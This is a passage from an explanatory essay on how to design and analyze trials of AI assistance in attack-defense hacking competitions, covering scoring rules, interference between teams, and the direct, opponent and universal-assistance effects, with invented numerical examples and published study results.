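# Measuring the effect of AI assistance in attack-defense hacking competitions when teams affect one another's results

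## What is an attack-defense competition, and what would a trial of AI assistance in one compare?

An attack-defense competition is a hacking contest in which every team runs the same vulnerable services, attacks the other teams' copies and protects its own. It is a type of capture the flag (CTF) contest. A flag is a short secret string, which a team submits to prove that it broke into the place where the organizers hid it. The best-known attack-defense competition is the final at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. DEF CON has held a CTF every year since 1996, according to SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), a finalist's account on a security firm's blog. Other events run online, such as FAUST CTF, which lasted nine hours in September 2025 and had 140 teams, according to the listing site CTFtime (2025).

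Teams now use AI in these contests. A language model can read a service's code, point to likely flaws and write programs that exploit them. An experiment could measure how much this raises a team's score, but it is hard to design because the score also depends on whether the team's opponents have AI. Opponents with AI may steal more of its flags and lose fewer of their own.

### How a game runs

The organizers build a virtual machine, a complete computer in software, and give every team a copy. It runs several services, each with security flaws. ENOWARS's *Playing a CTF*, the players' guide to one online competition, calls this machine the Vulnbox. The network between teams stays closed for the first hour while each team gets its machine running and starts looking for flaws, knowing that every opponent has the same ones. Then the network opens, and teams sometimes exploit the easy flaws immediately.

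The game is divided into ticks, which are short rounds of fixed length. At RabaCTF, where each team maintains four web services, a tick lasts two minutes. In every tick, the organizers' program visits each machine and, like an ordinary user, registers, logs in, uses the services and saves a new flag in each one. It also checks that the flags from the last five ticks are still there, using a private token to retrieve each one. Opponents don't have these tokens, so they have to exploit a flaw to get a flag.

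A team that finds such a flaw writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, and runs the exploit against every other team. New flags arrive every few minutes, so teams automate their attacks to keep capturing them. The Friendly Maltese Citizens, the team in the SRLabs account, had a script that ran their exploits against all opponents every tick and submitted the flags it captured.

Meanwhile, the team has to patch its own copy of the service, which means closing the same hole without breaking it. The organizers' visits also check that the service is available, so a team loses points if it switches the service off. Blocking only opponents' traffic is difficult too, because ENOWARS rewrites the sender's address on all game traffic, and a team can't use that address to tell attacks from official visits.

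In the 2018 DEF CON final, by contrast, the organizers, Order of the Overflow, ran all the machines themselves, tested every patch that a team submitted and installed only the ones that left the service working. Their rulebook, *A New Order for a New Era*, also capped how many bytes a patch could change in most services.

### How teams earn points

Teams usually earn points by stealing other teams' flags, protecting their own, and keeping their services running. Players call the last of these uptime, or SLA, for "service level agreement". How much each counts toward the score varies a good deal between events.

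At DEF CON in 2018, attack and defense each counted for 40 percent of the total score, and a side contest, described in the next part, counted for the other 20. Uptime earned nothing. A team got one attack point per stolen flag. In each tick with successful exploits, it also got one defense point for each of its services that nobody broke into. The organizers then scaled the points in each category so that the top team received the category's full share. The final table in Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018) gives DEFKOR00T 400 points for attack and PPP 314.25, so PPP stole about 79 percent as many flags. PPP did better on defense, 400 to 376.6, and in the side contest, 200 to 163.7, but lost overall, 914 to 940.

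CBSCTF, by contrast, has no defense points. It multiplies a team's points on each service by that service's uptime, so a service that was up half the time keeps half its points. A theft earns more points when the victim is further ahead of the thief. The effect of an AI tool that mostly helped with patching would show up directly in the 2018 defense column, but CBSCTF has no equivalent column. Anyone planning a trial therefore has to specify the outcome measure before the game, in more detail than just "score".

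### Contests where the target does not respond

Most CTFs follow a different format, called Jeopardy after the quiz show, in which organizers post a board of puzzles, each worth a fixed number of points. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, describe a typical one held at a university, with 17 challenges worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points each, 7,700 in total, and 24 hours to solve them. A puzzle stays the same after someone solves it, and its difficulty doesn't depend on who else is playing.

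King-of-the-hill contests fall in between. In the version that gives the format its name, teams fight for control of one machine, and whoever holds it collects points. Often there is no shared machine, and the organizers instead rank the teams' submissions repeatedly. The side contest at DEF CON in 2018 worked this way, with 10 points per tick for first place, then 6, 3, 2 and 1. Because only rank counts, a team's points depend on how its rivals do, but no team has services of its own to protect.

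AI has raised the question of which format competitions should use. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026), a post for the security firm OtterSec, which put up $100,000 for new formats, reports that by mid-2026 AI was solving most Jeopardy challenges at the first attempt. If every team scores near the maximum, the remaining differences depend on luck or on how much computing a team can buy. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Cybersecurity AI* that the field should move to attack-defense. Their evidence is their own hacking agent's results in five Jeopardy events, so their case for attack-defense rests on the weakness of the Jeopardy format.

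Debono is less sure about the remedy. He complains that the outcome in attack-defense often depends on preparation, such as who can copy exploits automatically and who has the best tools for disguising their own. In a trial, the measured effect of AI might therefore be large or small depending on what software the teams had written for themselves before they were given a model.

### A basic trial and its two assumptions

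In the simplest trial, researchers recruit teams, give a randomly chosen half of them the AI tool under study, and have all the teams compete. They then compare the average scores of teams with the tool (assisted teams) and teams without it (unassisted teams).

Statisticians describe the aim of such a trial in terms of potential outcomes, an idea that goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each team has two possible scores, Y(1) with AI and Y(0) without it, and the effect of AI on that team is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each team plays the game only once, either with AI or without it. The trial instead aims to estimate the average difference over all the teams, which the lottery makes possible.

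A small invented example shows why. Here are four teams, two strong and two weak, and AI is worth exactly 10 points to each.

| Team | Score without AI, Y(0) | Score with AI, Y(1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 |
| B | 70 | 80 |
| C | 30 | 40 |
| D | 20 | 30 |

Suppose the strong teams, A and B, are also the keenest to use AI and choose to do so. The assisted teams average 85 and the unassisted teams 25, so AI appears to add 60 points. If the two assisted teams are instead chosen at random, there are six possible draws, with differences of 60, 20, 10, 10, 0 and −40. Their average is 10, which is the true effect. A single draw can still be far off, as the first and last are. Adding more teams reduces this random error but doesn't correct for self-selection. If four thousand teams sorted themselves in the same way, the difference would still be 60.

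The table also takes something for granted: it gives each team only two possible scores. In a drug trial that is usually fair. A patient's blood pressure depends on whether that patient takes the pill, and it makes no difference whether the patient in the next bed got the pill or a placebo. This is the assumption of no interference, where interference means that one participant's treatment changes another participant's outcome. (Vaccines are the familiar exception in medicine, since a vaccinated neighbor is less likely to infect you.)

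In a shared competition, many teams attack one another at the same time in a single game. With 12 teams there are 2¹², or 4,096, ways to hand out the tool, and in principle a team could finish with a different score under each of them. A team's "score with AI" could therefore be any of 2,048 numbers, one for each way of equipping the other eleven teams. Assigning the tool by lottery still spreads strong and weak teams over both groups, but it doesn't prevent teams in one group from taking points from teams in the other.

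### Teams that chose their own tools

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and competitions, has published two comparisons that show the problem with letting teams decide for themselves whether to use AI instead of assigning it by lottery. Interference between teams is a minor concern in both because the data come from puzzle competitions.

The earlier event, NeuroGrid, ran for 72 hours in November 2025. In it, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of the same 36 challenges. Of these, 87 AI teams (72.5 percent) and 441 human-only teams (46 percent) solved at least one. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that the AI teams' overall solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. Among the top 5 percent of teams, it was 1.69 times as high, and the AI teams were also about four times as fast. However, the best human-only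 team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

The 3.2 figure is an average of the ratios for each challenge, so a challenge that very few human-only teams solved can weigh heavily in it. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rates were 27 and 16 percent, a ratio of 1.7. Combining those rates with the counts above gives roughly 20 and 7 percent among all teams that attempted at least one challenge, a ratio of about 2.7. All three ratios show an advantage over human-only teams, but they differ too much for any one of them to be quoted as the size of that advantage.

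None of these results isolates the effect of AI. Hack The Box calls the benchmark a controlled comparison, and it did hold the puzzles and hours constant, but it doesn't report assigning teams to use AI at random. One of the AI entrants, which won the $50,000 top prize, was the agent that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues develop professionally. More than half of the human-only teams that tried a challenge solved none, which may reflect who entered as much as their lack of AI. Looking only at the top 5 percent doesn't fix this, because AI affects which teams rank there.

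Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 AI agent accounts on 54 teams in the 2026 event, a competition for company security teams. Seventeen of those teams finished in the top 25, and another 16 finished between places 26 and 100. But only 46 of the agent accounts were active, and agent accounts earned only 4.6 percent of all points. Having an agent account is also a poor measure of AI assistance, since a player who pasted code into a chatbot from an ordinary account would have counted as human. Hack The Box said in a statement that its findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better", as reported in ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026).

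Comparing years instead of teams would not isolate the effect of AI assistance either. In Hack The Box's annual company event, the median solve time fell from 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024 to 827 in 2026, and the number of teams that solved every puzzle rose from 2 to 15. AI improved a great deal over that period, but the company also changed the puzzles, and the teams' preparation and their own tools may have improved too.

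### How things stand

The DEF CON 34 finals, in August 2026, had the strongest field of any attack-defense event but no unassisted group to compare with AI-assisted teams. Of the 686 teams that entered the qualifying round, 12 reached the finals. Newspim reporter 이경태 (Lee Kyung-tae, 2026) wrote that the qualifying round penalized solutions by AI alone, while the finals allowed AI without restriction. The organizers had no reason to make any team play without it.

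The 2026 scores don't separate the effect of AI agents from the skill of the team using them. The team Blue Water won with 578,103 points, 123,306 ahead of the runner-up, according to Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the team. A year earlier, Blue Water had won LiveCTF, a one-on-one side event at DEF CON, with an autonomous agent that solved three of the challenges in its five matches. The agents may explain the 2026 margin, but Blue Water had also come second in the main contest in 2025, and the other finalists in 2026 were free to use agents too.

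Other researchers have observed AI assistance in a live contest without an unassisted comparison group. At the university event with 17 puzzles, Tang and colleagues gave an AI assistant to the 41 of 95 players who agreed to take part, and logged 2,299 chat messages. Players who reported high expertise in both security and using AI generally scored highest. This matches the pattern of teams A and B in the invented table, and suggests that comparing volunteers with everyone else would overstate the tool's benefit.

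Researchers have run a properly randomized trial of AI assistance in hacking, though against passive targets. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the trial, which the research institute RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on hacking challenges, half with access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and half without. The main outcome was completion of three attack chains, each a full operation from first access to final goal. Most effects were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, which left little room for a difference. Refusals were also an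 obstacle, since half of the people with AI access had a model decline a request.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND reran the same challenges with models from April 2026. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs, did the work under simple prompts and light supervision. It solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. People in the trial had eight hours. The retest had no human group and no random assignment, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI helps a person. Still, agents now finish in an hour what people with 2025 chatbots almost never finished, so the earlier null result is weak evidence about the effect of AI assistance today.

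Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind need active defenders, who can notice an attack and respond. They add that AI may be helping defenders too, which a test of offense alone leaves out. They expect tests with active defenders to cost more and the results to depend on how good the defenders are. An attack-defense competition has active defenders because every team both attacks and defends. The DEF CON finals have such live opponents but don't randomly assign AI assistance, as RAND's trial did with passive targets. I have found no randomized trial of AI assistance among human teams in an attack-defense competition, though one may exist.

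## How does one team's AI assistance change another team's score?

When one team gets an AI tool, the scores of teams without it can rise or fall. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar compete against one another and only Ash gets the tool. The tool doesn't change the skill of Cedar's players, but their score still changes, partly because Ash and Birch act differently on the network and partly because of how the organizers count points.

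### During a game

The most direct effect is that the assisted team can steal more flags. If ticks last two minutes and the tool helps Ash find a working exploit an hour sooner, Ash can steal 30 more flags from each opponent's copy of that service. Whether Cedar loses points for this depends on the rules. In Cyber Mayhem, Hack The Box's two-team format, a team gets up to 300 points for the flags it captures and up to 200 for keeping its services available, but loses none when its own flags are stolen.

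Ash can also use the tool to patch its own services. If it closes a hole an hour sooner, Birch and Cedar each capture 30 fewer flags. A patch can matter more to an opponent in a two-team match, where that hole may have been the only way to score, than in a 20-team competition, where Ash is one of 19 targets. In an experiment separate from their Jeopardy results, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran AI agents against each other in 23 Cyber Mayhem matches of 15 minutes each. Counting each team in each match separately, the agents patched at least one flaw in 54.3 percent of cases and broke into the opponent's machine in 28.3 percent. That suggests early patching could matter as much as stealing flags, though the agents both patched a flaw and kept their services fully available in only 23.9 percent of cases. The model they used dated from May 2025, and current ones are much stronger. Every team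 had the same agents, so the matches don't show how much an unassisted opponent would have lost.

A team under attack may also move people from offense to defense. Suppose four of Cedar's six players are writing exploits when Ash breaks in, and two of them stop to find the hole. Cedar then steals less from Birch, so Birch gains from a tool it doesn't have. *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* (Goohs, Savin and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of trade-off. Each side picks the most valuable set of exploits or patches that fits its budget, and can predict the other's choice and adjust to it. These adjustments eventually repeat in a cycle. Because this is a mathematical model, it can't be used to determine how many people real teams move. A team with separate AI agents for attack and defense, like those in the Cyber Mayhem matches, may not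 need to move anyone.

Ash's discoveries can also help its rivals. When Ash attacks Cedar, Cedar's players can find the exploit in the network traffic, patch the vulnerability and use the same attack against Birch. *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues, 2016) reports that a team that uses an exploit at DEF CON may have the same exploit used against it within minutes.

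The best evidence of how often teams copy one another's exploits comes from the 2013 DEF CON final. In *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises*, Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) analyzed about 10 million attacks by its 20 teams. For just under 35 percent of the distinct attacks, more than one team had sent the same payload (the data that carries out the attack) to the same target. Attacks by teams that weren't the first to use a payload made up almost 90 percent of the total. Identical payloads don't prove copying, because two teams can write the same short exploit or use the same public tool. The analysis also misses copied payloads that a team altered before reusing, and it counts attempted attacks rather than stolen flags. But even if only a fraction of the repeated attacks were copies, one AI-written exploit could raise the attack scores of several unassisted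 teams.

The risk of copying can also stop a team from attacking. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models two players who may be able to reuse an attack they detect. In one of its examples, neither player attacks, because one is good at copying and the other patches quickly. If neither can copy, each attacks as soon as it finds a flaw. So if AI makes Ash quick at copying, Cedar may hold back an exploit it would have used against an unassisted Ash.

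*Incentive-Compatible Experimental Design* (Toulis, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "strategic interference" for cases where competitors in an experiment change their behavior because of one another. In its example, two marketing firms compete for a contract, and the weaker firm may take bigger risks than usual in the hope of getting lucky. Cedar's players might do the same if they know that Ash has AI.

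Teams also choose whom to attack. The choice hardly matters while one script can hit every opponent, but once teams have patched their services differently, an exploit may need adapting for each target. If Ash patches well, Birch's players may give up on it and spend their time on Cedar. But CBSCTF gives extra points for stealing from teams further ahead, so if AI puts Ash in the lead, that rule may draw attacks away from Cedar and toward Ash.

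Some attacks harm the victim in ways other than stealing a flag. Seven fully automated systems played attack-defense in the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) report in *House Rules* that one team's exploits ended in an infinite loop, which used up the victim's processor time and could slow its other services. They didn't measure whether this changed any scores.

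At rwthCTF (2013), an online competition with about 65 active teams, several teams deleted flags after stealing them so that no other team could steal them. The rules gave a team its attack point only if the organizers' program could still retrieve the flag later, so deleting a flag earned the team nothing. It presumably also cancelled the points of any other team that had already stolen the same flag.

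### How scoring rules add to the effect

At DEF CON in 2013, the score as Nunes and colleagues describe it was:

score = (value of flags captured − value of flags lost) × availability

Suppose each flag is worth one point and all three teams keep their services fully available. Without AI, each team steals 40 flags from each of the others. With AI, Ash steals 60 from each opponent and loses 20 to each.

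| Team | Captured − lost, no AI | Score | Captured − lost, Ash has AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80 − 80 | 0 | 120 − 40 | 80 |
| Birch | 80 − 80 | 0 | 60 − 100 | −40 |
| Cedar | 80 − 80 | 0 | 60 − 100 | −40 |

Every flag one team gains is one that another loses, so with full availability the scores add up to zero. Ash's 80 points come from Birch and Cedar. If Cedar then copies Ash's exploit and uses it to take 20 more flags from Birch, Cedar rises to −20 and Birch falls to −60.

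The Cyber Grand Challenge multiplied its components instead. For each service in each round, a team's score was:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1. Security was 2 if nobody broke into the service and 1 if anyone did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six opponents the team broke into.

Suppose Cedar has full availability, nobody has broken into its service, and it has broken into three opponents' services, including Ash's. It scores 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3. Ash then gets AI assistance, patches its own service and breaks into Cedar's. Cedar loses its security bonus and one of its three successful attacks, so its score falls to 1 × 1 × 1.33 = 1.33. If Birch had already broken into Cedar's service, Cedar would have started at 1.5 and fallen to the same 1.33. Ash's AI assistance lowers Cedar's score by 1.67 points in the first case and 0.17 in the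 second. The effect depends on how strong the other teams' attacks already are, so a trial with weak opponents could give a very different answer from one with strong opponents.

Defending also lost teams points. A team that replaced a program scored zero on that service for one round, which gave rivals time to inspect the new version. Price and colleagues found that several teams lost points by patching services that nobody ever broke into. Attacks succeeded against only 20 of the 82 services. In a trial with a similar rule, Cedar could lose points by patching against an AI-assisted attack that never came.

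Letting teams inspect one another's patches also allowed deception. One team planted a decoy flaw that looked easy to exploit but couldn't be reached during the actual game, and several opponents wasted attacks on it. If AI makes decoys easy to write, Ash could lower its rivals' scores without improving its own code.

Under the 2018 DEF CON rules, Order of the Overflow scaled attack points to the top attacker's total, so a team's points could change even when its own thefts and losses didn't. Suppose Ash is the top attacker and AI helps it steal a quarter more flags, all of them from Birch. Cedar's scaled attack points fall by 20 percent, since 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. If another team remained the top attacker despite Ash's gain, Cedar's points wouldn't change.

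Another 2018 rule could help an unassisted team. Teams earned defense points only in ticks with successful attacks, so if nobody has an exploit, Cedar earns none for a service it has already patched. Once Ash's AI produces an exploit and Ash uses it on Birch, Cedar earns a point in every tick when the attack succeeds.

Some competitions split the value of a flag among all the teams that capture it. One is the eCTF, run by the US nonprofit MITRE, in which teams design secure devices and then attack one another's designs. Under MITRE's *Scoring System*, a flag gains value until a team first captures it. The teams that capture it divide that value in proportion to their shares, and a team gets fewer shares the longer it takes after the first capture. MITRE warns players that their scores can go down when another team captures a flag they already have.

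In an example with invented numbers, one of Birch's flags gains 50 points an hour until it is first captured. The first captor gets 10 shares of that value, and later captors get one share less for each hour of delay. Without AI, Cedar is the only team to capture the flag, at hour 11, and gets 550 points. With AI, Ash captures it at hour 6, which fixes its value at 300 points. Cedar still captures it at hour 11 but now gets 5 of the 15 shares, or 100 points. Cedar's players did the same work at the same time but earned 450 fewer points. Ash also gets the bonus for first capture, and Birch stops earning defensive points on that flag five hours earlier.

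King-of-the-hill contests have the same problem in a simpler form. Without AI, Ash, Birch and Cedar might each hold a machine for 20 minutes of an hour. If AI lets Ash hold it for 40, Birch and Cedar have 20 minutes left between them. In the 2018 version, which ranked solutions, Cedar would drop from 6 points per tick to 3 if Ash overtook it for second place. If Ash only matched Cedar's solution, Cedar would keep its 6, because tied teams each got the full points for their place.

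### Between matches

Suppose the teams instead play a series of two-team matches, and Cedar meets Ash first and Birch second. Cedar's players see Ash's AI-written exploit in the first match and use it in the second. Birch then loses flags because of an AI tool that neither team in that match has.

This can happen only if the same service, or a similar flaw, comes up again. The 23 Cyber Mayhem matches used 20 different machines, so some repeated even in a small experiment. Researchers can restart an AI agent with no memory of earlier matches, but they can't do that with people.

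Players also publish their methods. According to CTFtime, the organizers of FAUST CTF in 2025 offered €64 per service to the first team that exploited it and wrote up how. DEF CON's organizers release the recorded traffic after the final. Publishing this material doesn't harm a finished competition, but it would spoil a later trial that reused the same services. It may also favor assisted teams, whose tools can quickly find a write-up and adapt the exploit.

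Teams can also pass information to one another directly. MITRE bans teams from sharing flags but requires them to describe each attack in enough detail for the defender to fix the flaw. If organizers give defenders these descriptions before the contest ends, Ash's AI helps the teams that Ash attacked to patch their flaws.

Knowing how rivals behave is useful even when the services are new. Bao and colleagues recalculated the Cyber Grand Challenge final for Shellphish, the team that came third. They used the first 15 rounds to estimate what the opponents could do, then chose when Shellphish should attack and patch in the remaining rounds. Its score rose from 254,452 to 268,543, enough for second place. They assumed that the other teams would have played exactly as they did, which is doubtful if Shellphish had changed its attacks. Still, the result suggests that a team could gain from having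 met the same opponents before, and what it learned would depend on whether those opponents had AI at the time.

### What organizers can prevent

Organizers can weaken many of these effects, but the contest often becomes less realistic.

| Source of interference | What organizers can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying attacks from traffic | Run all the machines themselves and withhold the recordings | Real defenders can read their own logs, and AI may help them do it |
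| Choice of target | Run each exploit against every team automatically | Attackers no longer decide where to spend their effort |
| Moving people to defense | Give each team separate attack and defense crews | Small security teams do face this trade-off |
| Overloading or damaging services | Limit attempts and penalize disruption | Real attackers sometimes commit sabotage |
| Reacting to a rival's AI | Keep the assignment secret | Very little, since real defenders seldom know an attacker's tools |
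| Learning between matches | Use new services each time and delay write-ups | A lot of extra work, and the new services may differ in difficulty |

Several competitions already limit some of the ways teams affect one another. RabaCTF bans exploits that cause excessive load, and the Cyber Grand Challenge allowed only 10 attempts per round against each service of each opponent. DEF CON's organizers have delayed the traffic feed by minutes or hours in some years, and in others supplied it live with the senders' addresses hidden. In 2018 they released a service's traffic only after several teams had exploited it heavily or play on it had settled down. A delay gives the team that discovers an exploit a longer lead, but other teams can still start copying it before the game ends. Organizers can also try to keep secret which teams have AI, but players may guess from the speed of an attack.

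Two-team matches remove third parties. Cedar has only one target, and it can't use Ash's exploit against Birch until a later match. But Cedar's whole score depends on a single opponent, and researchers can no longer see how teams divide their attention among many.

The effects of scaling and splitting points are easier to deal with. Researchers can record who stole which flag and when, and analyze the number of flags stolen instead of the official scores. The number of flags Cedar stole wouldn't change just because Ash stole more from Birch. The official rules would still influence these counts, though, because teams play to win. If the rules reward attacks on the leader, the leader will probably lose more flags.

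Theft and early patching are the hardest effects to remove. Organizers could stop Ash from attacking Cedar and give Cedar a copy of Ash's services that Ash can't patch. But Cedar would then attack a passive target, as people did in RAND's trial, so the result would no longer show how AI assistance works against opponents who respond.

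## Which effect is being estimated, and what does the simple comparison measure?

A team may gain from getting an AI tool, lose when its opponents get one, and end up better or worse off when everyone has one. These three effects can differ in size and even in direction, so researchers can't estimate "the effect of AI" until they choose an estimand, the exact quantity to estimate. The simple comparison of assisted with unassisted teams often measures none of the three.

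### From thousands of possible scores to four

In a shared competition among 12 teams, each team has 4,096 possible scores, one for each way of assigning AI assistance across the teams, and a trial reveals only one of them. *A systematic investigation of classical causal inference strategies under mis-specification* (Karwa and Airoldi, 2018) shows that no experiment can identify a causal effect in this situation without an assumption about how one participant's treatment affects another's outcome. Researchers who drop the usual assumption that there is no such effect therefore need a weaker assumption in its place.

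Researchers often use an exposure mapping, a rule that summarizes everyone else's treatment in a few categories. If two ways of assigning the treatment give a participant the same summary, the participant's outcome must be the same under both, as the review *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) states. In a shared competition, the rule might count a team's assisted opponents. With 12 teams, each team has between 0 and 11 assisted opponents and either has AI itself or doesn't, so it has 24 possible scores instead of 4,096. A cruder rule that records only whether most of the opponents have AI would leave four.

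Any such rule can be wrong. Counting assisted opponents assumes that Cedar's score falls by the same amount whether the tool goes to Ash, the strongest team in the field, or to Birch, the weakest. If that's false, two competitions with the same number of assisted teams can give different results, and the analysis will treat the difference as noise.

A two-team match avoids most of this problem. Each team has only one opponent, so it has four possible outcomes, provided that neither team uses anything it learned from earlier matches. These outcomes are written as Y(own, opponent), with 1 for AI and 0 for no AI, so Y(1,0) is the outcome of an assisted team against an unassisted one. From here on, each Y is an average over all the teams in the study and the opponents they might meet.

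### Three effects and a gap

Suppose these are the average numbers of flags a team captures per match. The numbers are invented.

| | Opponent has no AI | Opponent has AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team has no AI** | 4 | 2 |
| **Team has AI** | 7 | 5 |

The direct effect, τ, is the change in a team's outcome when it gains AI and its opponent's treatment stays the same:

τ = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = 7 − 4 = 3

The opponent effect, δ, is the amount by which a team's outcome falls when its opponent gains AI:

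δ = Y(0,0) − Y(0,1) = 4 − 2 = 2

The effect of universal assistance is the change in the average outcome when all teams have AI instead of none:

τ − δ = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = 5 − 4 = 1

Both effects in this table are the same whichever row or column is used to calculate them. AI also adds 3 flags when the opponent is assisted (5 − 2), and an opponent's AI also reduces an assisted team's total by 2 flags (7 − 5).

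Now suppose that researchers run only mixed matches, in which one team has AI and the other doesn't, and toss a coin before each match to decide which. The assisted teams average 7 flags and the unassisted teams 2. The gap is 5, which is larger than any of the three effects:

Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) = τ + δ = 3 + 2 = 5

To measure what AI did for the assisted teams, researchers need to know what those teams would have captured without it against the same unassisted opponents, which is 4. The unassisted teams in the trial captured only 2 because all of their opponents had AI, so they are the wrong comparison group. The coin toss makes the two groups equally skilled on average, but it can't give them the same kind of opponent. Running more matches would make the estimate of 5 more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

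Karwa and Airoldi derive the size of this error for a simple model in which each treated neighbor changes a participant's outcome by the same amount. In this model, the simple comparison overestimates the direct effect if treating one participant harms the others, and underestimates it if treatment helps them. The estimate could be too low in a hacking contest if unassisted teams copied so many AI-written exploits that they gained more than they lost. With two participants who affect each other, the error is the whole opponent effect, as in the mixed matches. With many teams in one competition, the error can be much smaller, as the next section explains.

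When the outcome is flags captured, the number Ash takes from Birch depends mainly on how well Ash attacks and how well Birch defends. So τ mostly reflects how AI affects attack, δ mostly reflects how it affects defense, and the effect of universal assistance shows which side gains more. In the table, the two teams together capture 8 flags per match without AI and 10 when both have it, so attackers gain more.

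But different averages can produce the same gap. Suppose a team averages 4 flags when neither side has AI, 6 when only the team has it, 1 when only the opponent has it, and 3 when both do. The gap in mixed matches is again 5, but τ is now 2 and δ is 3, so defenders gain more and giving everyone AI reduces the average by 1 flag. Researchers who saw only the gap couldn't tell which of the two situations they were in.

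### Why wins and ranks can't show an overall gain

Suppose instead that the outcome is winning the match, and that an assisted team beats an unassisted one 70 percent of the time.

| | Opponent has no AI | Opponent has AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team has no AI** | 50% | 30% |
| **Team has AI** | 70% | 50% |

The gap between assisted and unassisted teams in mixed matches is 40 percentage points. The direct effect is a 20-point increase, from 50% to 70%, and the opponent effect is a 20-point decrease, from 50% to 30%. The effect of universal assistance is zero.

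That zero follows from how wins are counted, so it is not evidence about AI. Every match has one winner and one loser (a draw can count as half a win for each), so the average win rate is 50 percent whatever tools the teams have. Even if AI allowed every team to find every flaw within a minute, the average win rate would still be 50 percent.

The average win rate is known in advance to be 50% both when all teams have AI and when none do, so the direct effect on the average win rate is always exactly half the gap in mixed matches. Researchers can therefore calculate it from mixed matches alone, but they can't do this with flags, because the corresponding flag averages aren't known in advance.

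An average of zero can also hide changes for particular teams. If AI helped weak teams most, a strong team's win rate might fall from 80 to 65 percent while a weak team's rose from 20 to 35. The figure of 20 points can't be right for every pairing either, since a team that already wins 95 percent of its matches can gain only 5 more. The Bradley–Terry model, explained in a later section, deals with this by converting win rates into ratings of strength.

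Ranks have the same limitation as wins. In a field of 12 teams, the average rank is always 6.5. The 2013 DEF CON score also has this limitation when every service stays up, because the scores then add up to zero. DEF CON's 2018 scaling would have left all attack points the same if every team had stolen twice as many flags.

To show an overall gain, researchers need an outcome that can improve for all teams at once. Three such outcomes are easy to record, but each can mislead in a different way.

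| Outcome | Can the average change when all teams get AI? | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, ranks, flags captured minus flags lost | No | A zero looks like a finding |
| Flags captured | Yes | Nobody can steal a flag from a service that is down |
| Time to first capture | Yes | Some services never fall, so they have no time to record |
| Uptime | Yes | A service can be up and still full of holes |

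Time to first capture needs the most care. Suppose that without AI, ten services fall in a typical match, five after 20 minutes and five after two hours, for an average of 70 minutes. Then everyone gets AI. Attackers are no faster, but defenders now patch the five services that took two hours to capture before anyone exploits them. The average time drops to 20 minutes, which looks like a big improvement in attack, but attackers now capture half as many services. Reporting the share of services captured within a fixed time, such as two hours, avoids this mistake because that share would drop by half.

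The number of flags captured also depends on both how many flaws a team finds and how soon it finds them. A team that has an exploit ready earlier captures more flags even if it finds no additional flaws. Counting the services a team broke into would be a better way to study whether AI finds flaws that people miss.

### Which effect answers which question about misuse?

Much of the interest in these trials comes from worry about AI-aided attacks on real systems. The answer depends on what the defenders have.

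| Question | Comparison | In the flag example |
|---|---|---|
| How much does AI add for attackers when defenders have none? | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| How much does it add when defenders already have it? | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| What changes if both sides go from no AI to AI? | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 5 − 4 = 1 |

The first comparison, with unaided defenders, fits cases such as a small company that has no security staff and won't adopt AI defenses soon. The second fits better for a bank that already runs such defenses. The third applies to a model that anyone can get, once attackers and defenders have both had time to adopt it. A fourth comparison, Y(1,0) − Y(1,1), measures the benefit of giving defenders AI when attackers already have it. In the example, giving defenders AI prevents 2 of the 7 captures.

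The gap of 5 compares an aided attacker facing an unaided defender with an unaided attacker facing an aided defender. Both sides change at once, so the gap isn't an answer to any of these questions. An organizer deciding whether to allow AI might still want to know it, because it shows how far ahead of unassisted teams the assisted teams would finish.

RAND's trial, in which people attacked passive targets, addresses only the first question, and only for defenders who don't respond. An attack-defense competition can address all of them, but it is an imperfect model of crime. If AI takes over Ash's patching and frees two players to write exploits, some of the flags in τ come from those players' work. A criminal group usually has no services under attack by its victims, so it wouldn't get this part of the gain. Similarly, an assisted opponent can lower Cedar's captures by keeping its players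 busy with defense, in which case δ overstates how much AI improves patching. To separate AI's effects on attack and defense, researchers could give one team the tool for attack only and the other team the tool for defense only. That would be a different treatment, though, and fewer real teams would use AI that way.

"No AI" also needs a careful definition. By late 2026 few serious teams work without AI, so comparing AI for all teams with AI for none may describe conditions that no longer exist. The same four cells can be used with 0 meaning last year's model and 1 meaning the new one. τ is then what a team gains by upgrading while its opponent keeps the old model.

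### When the effects don't add up

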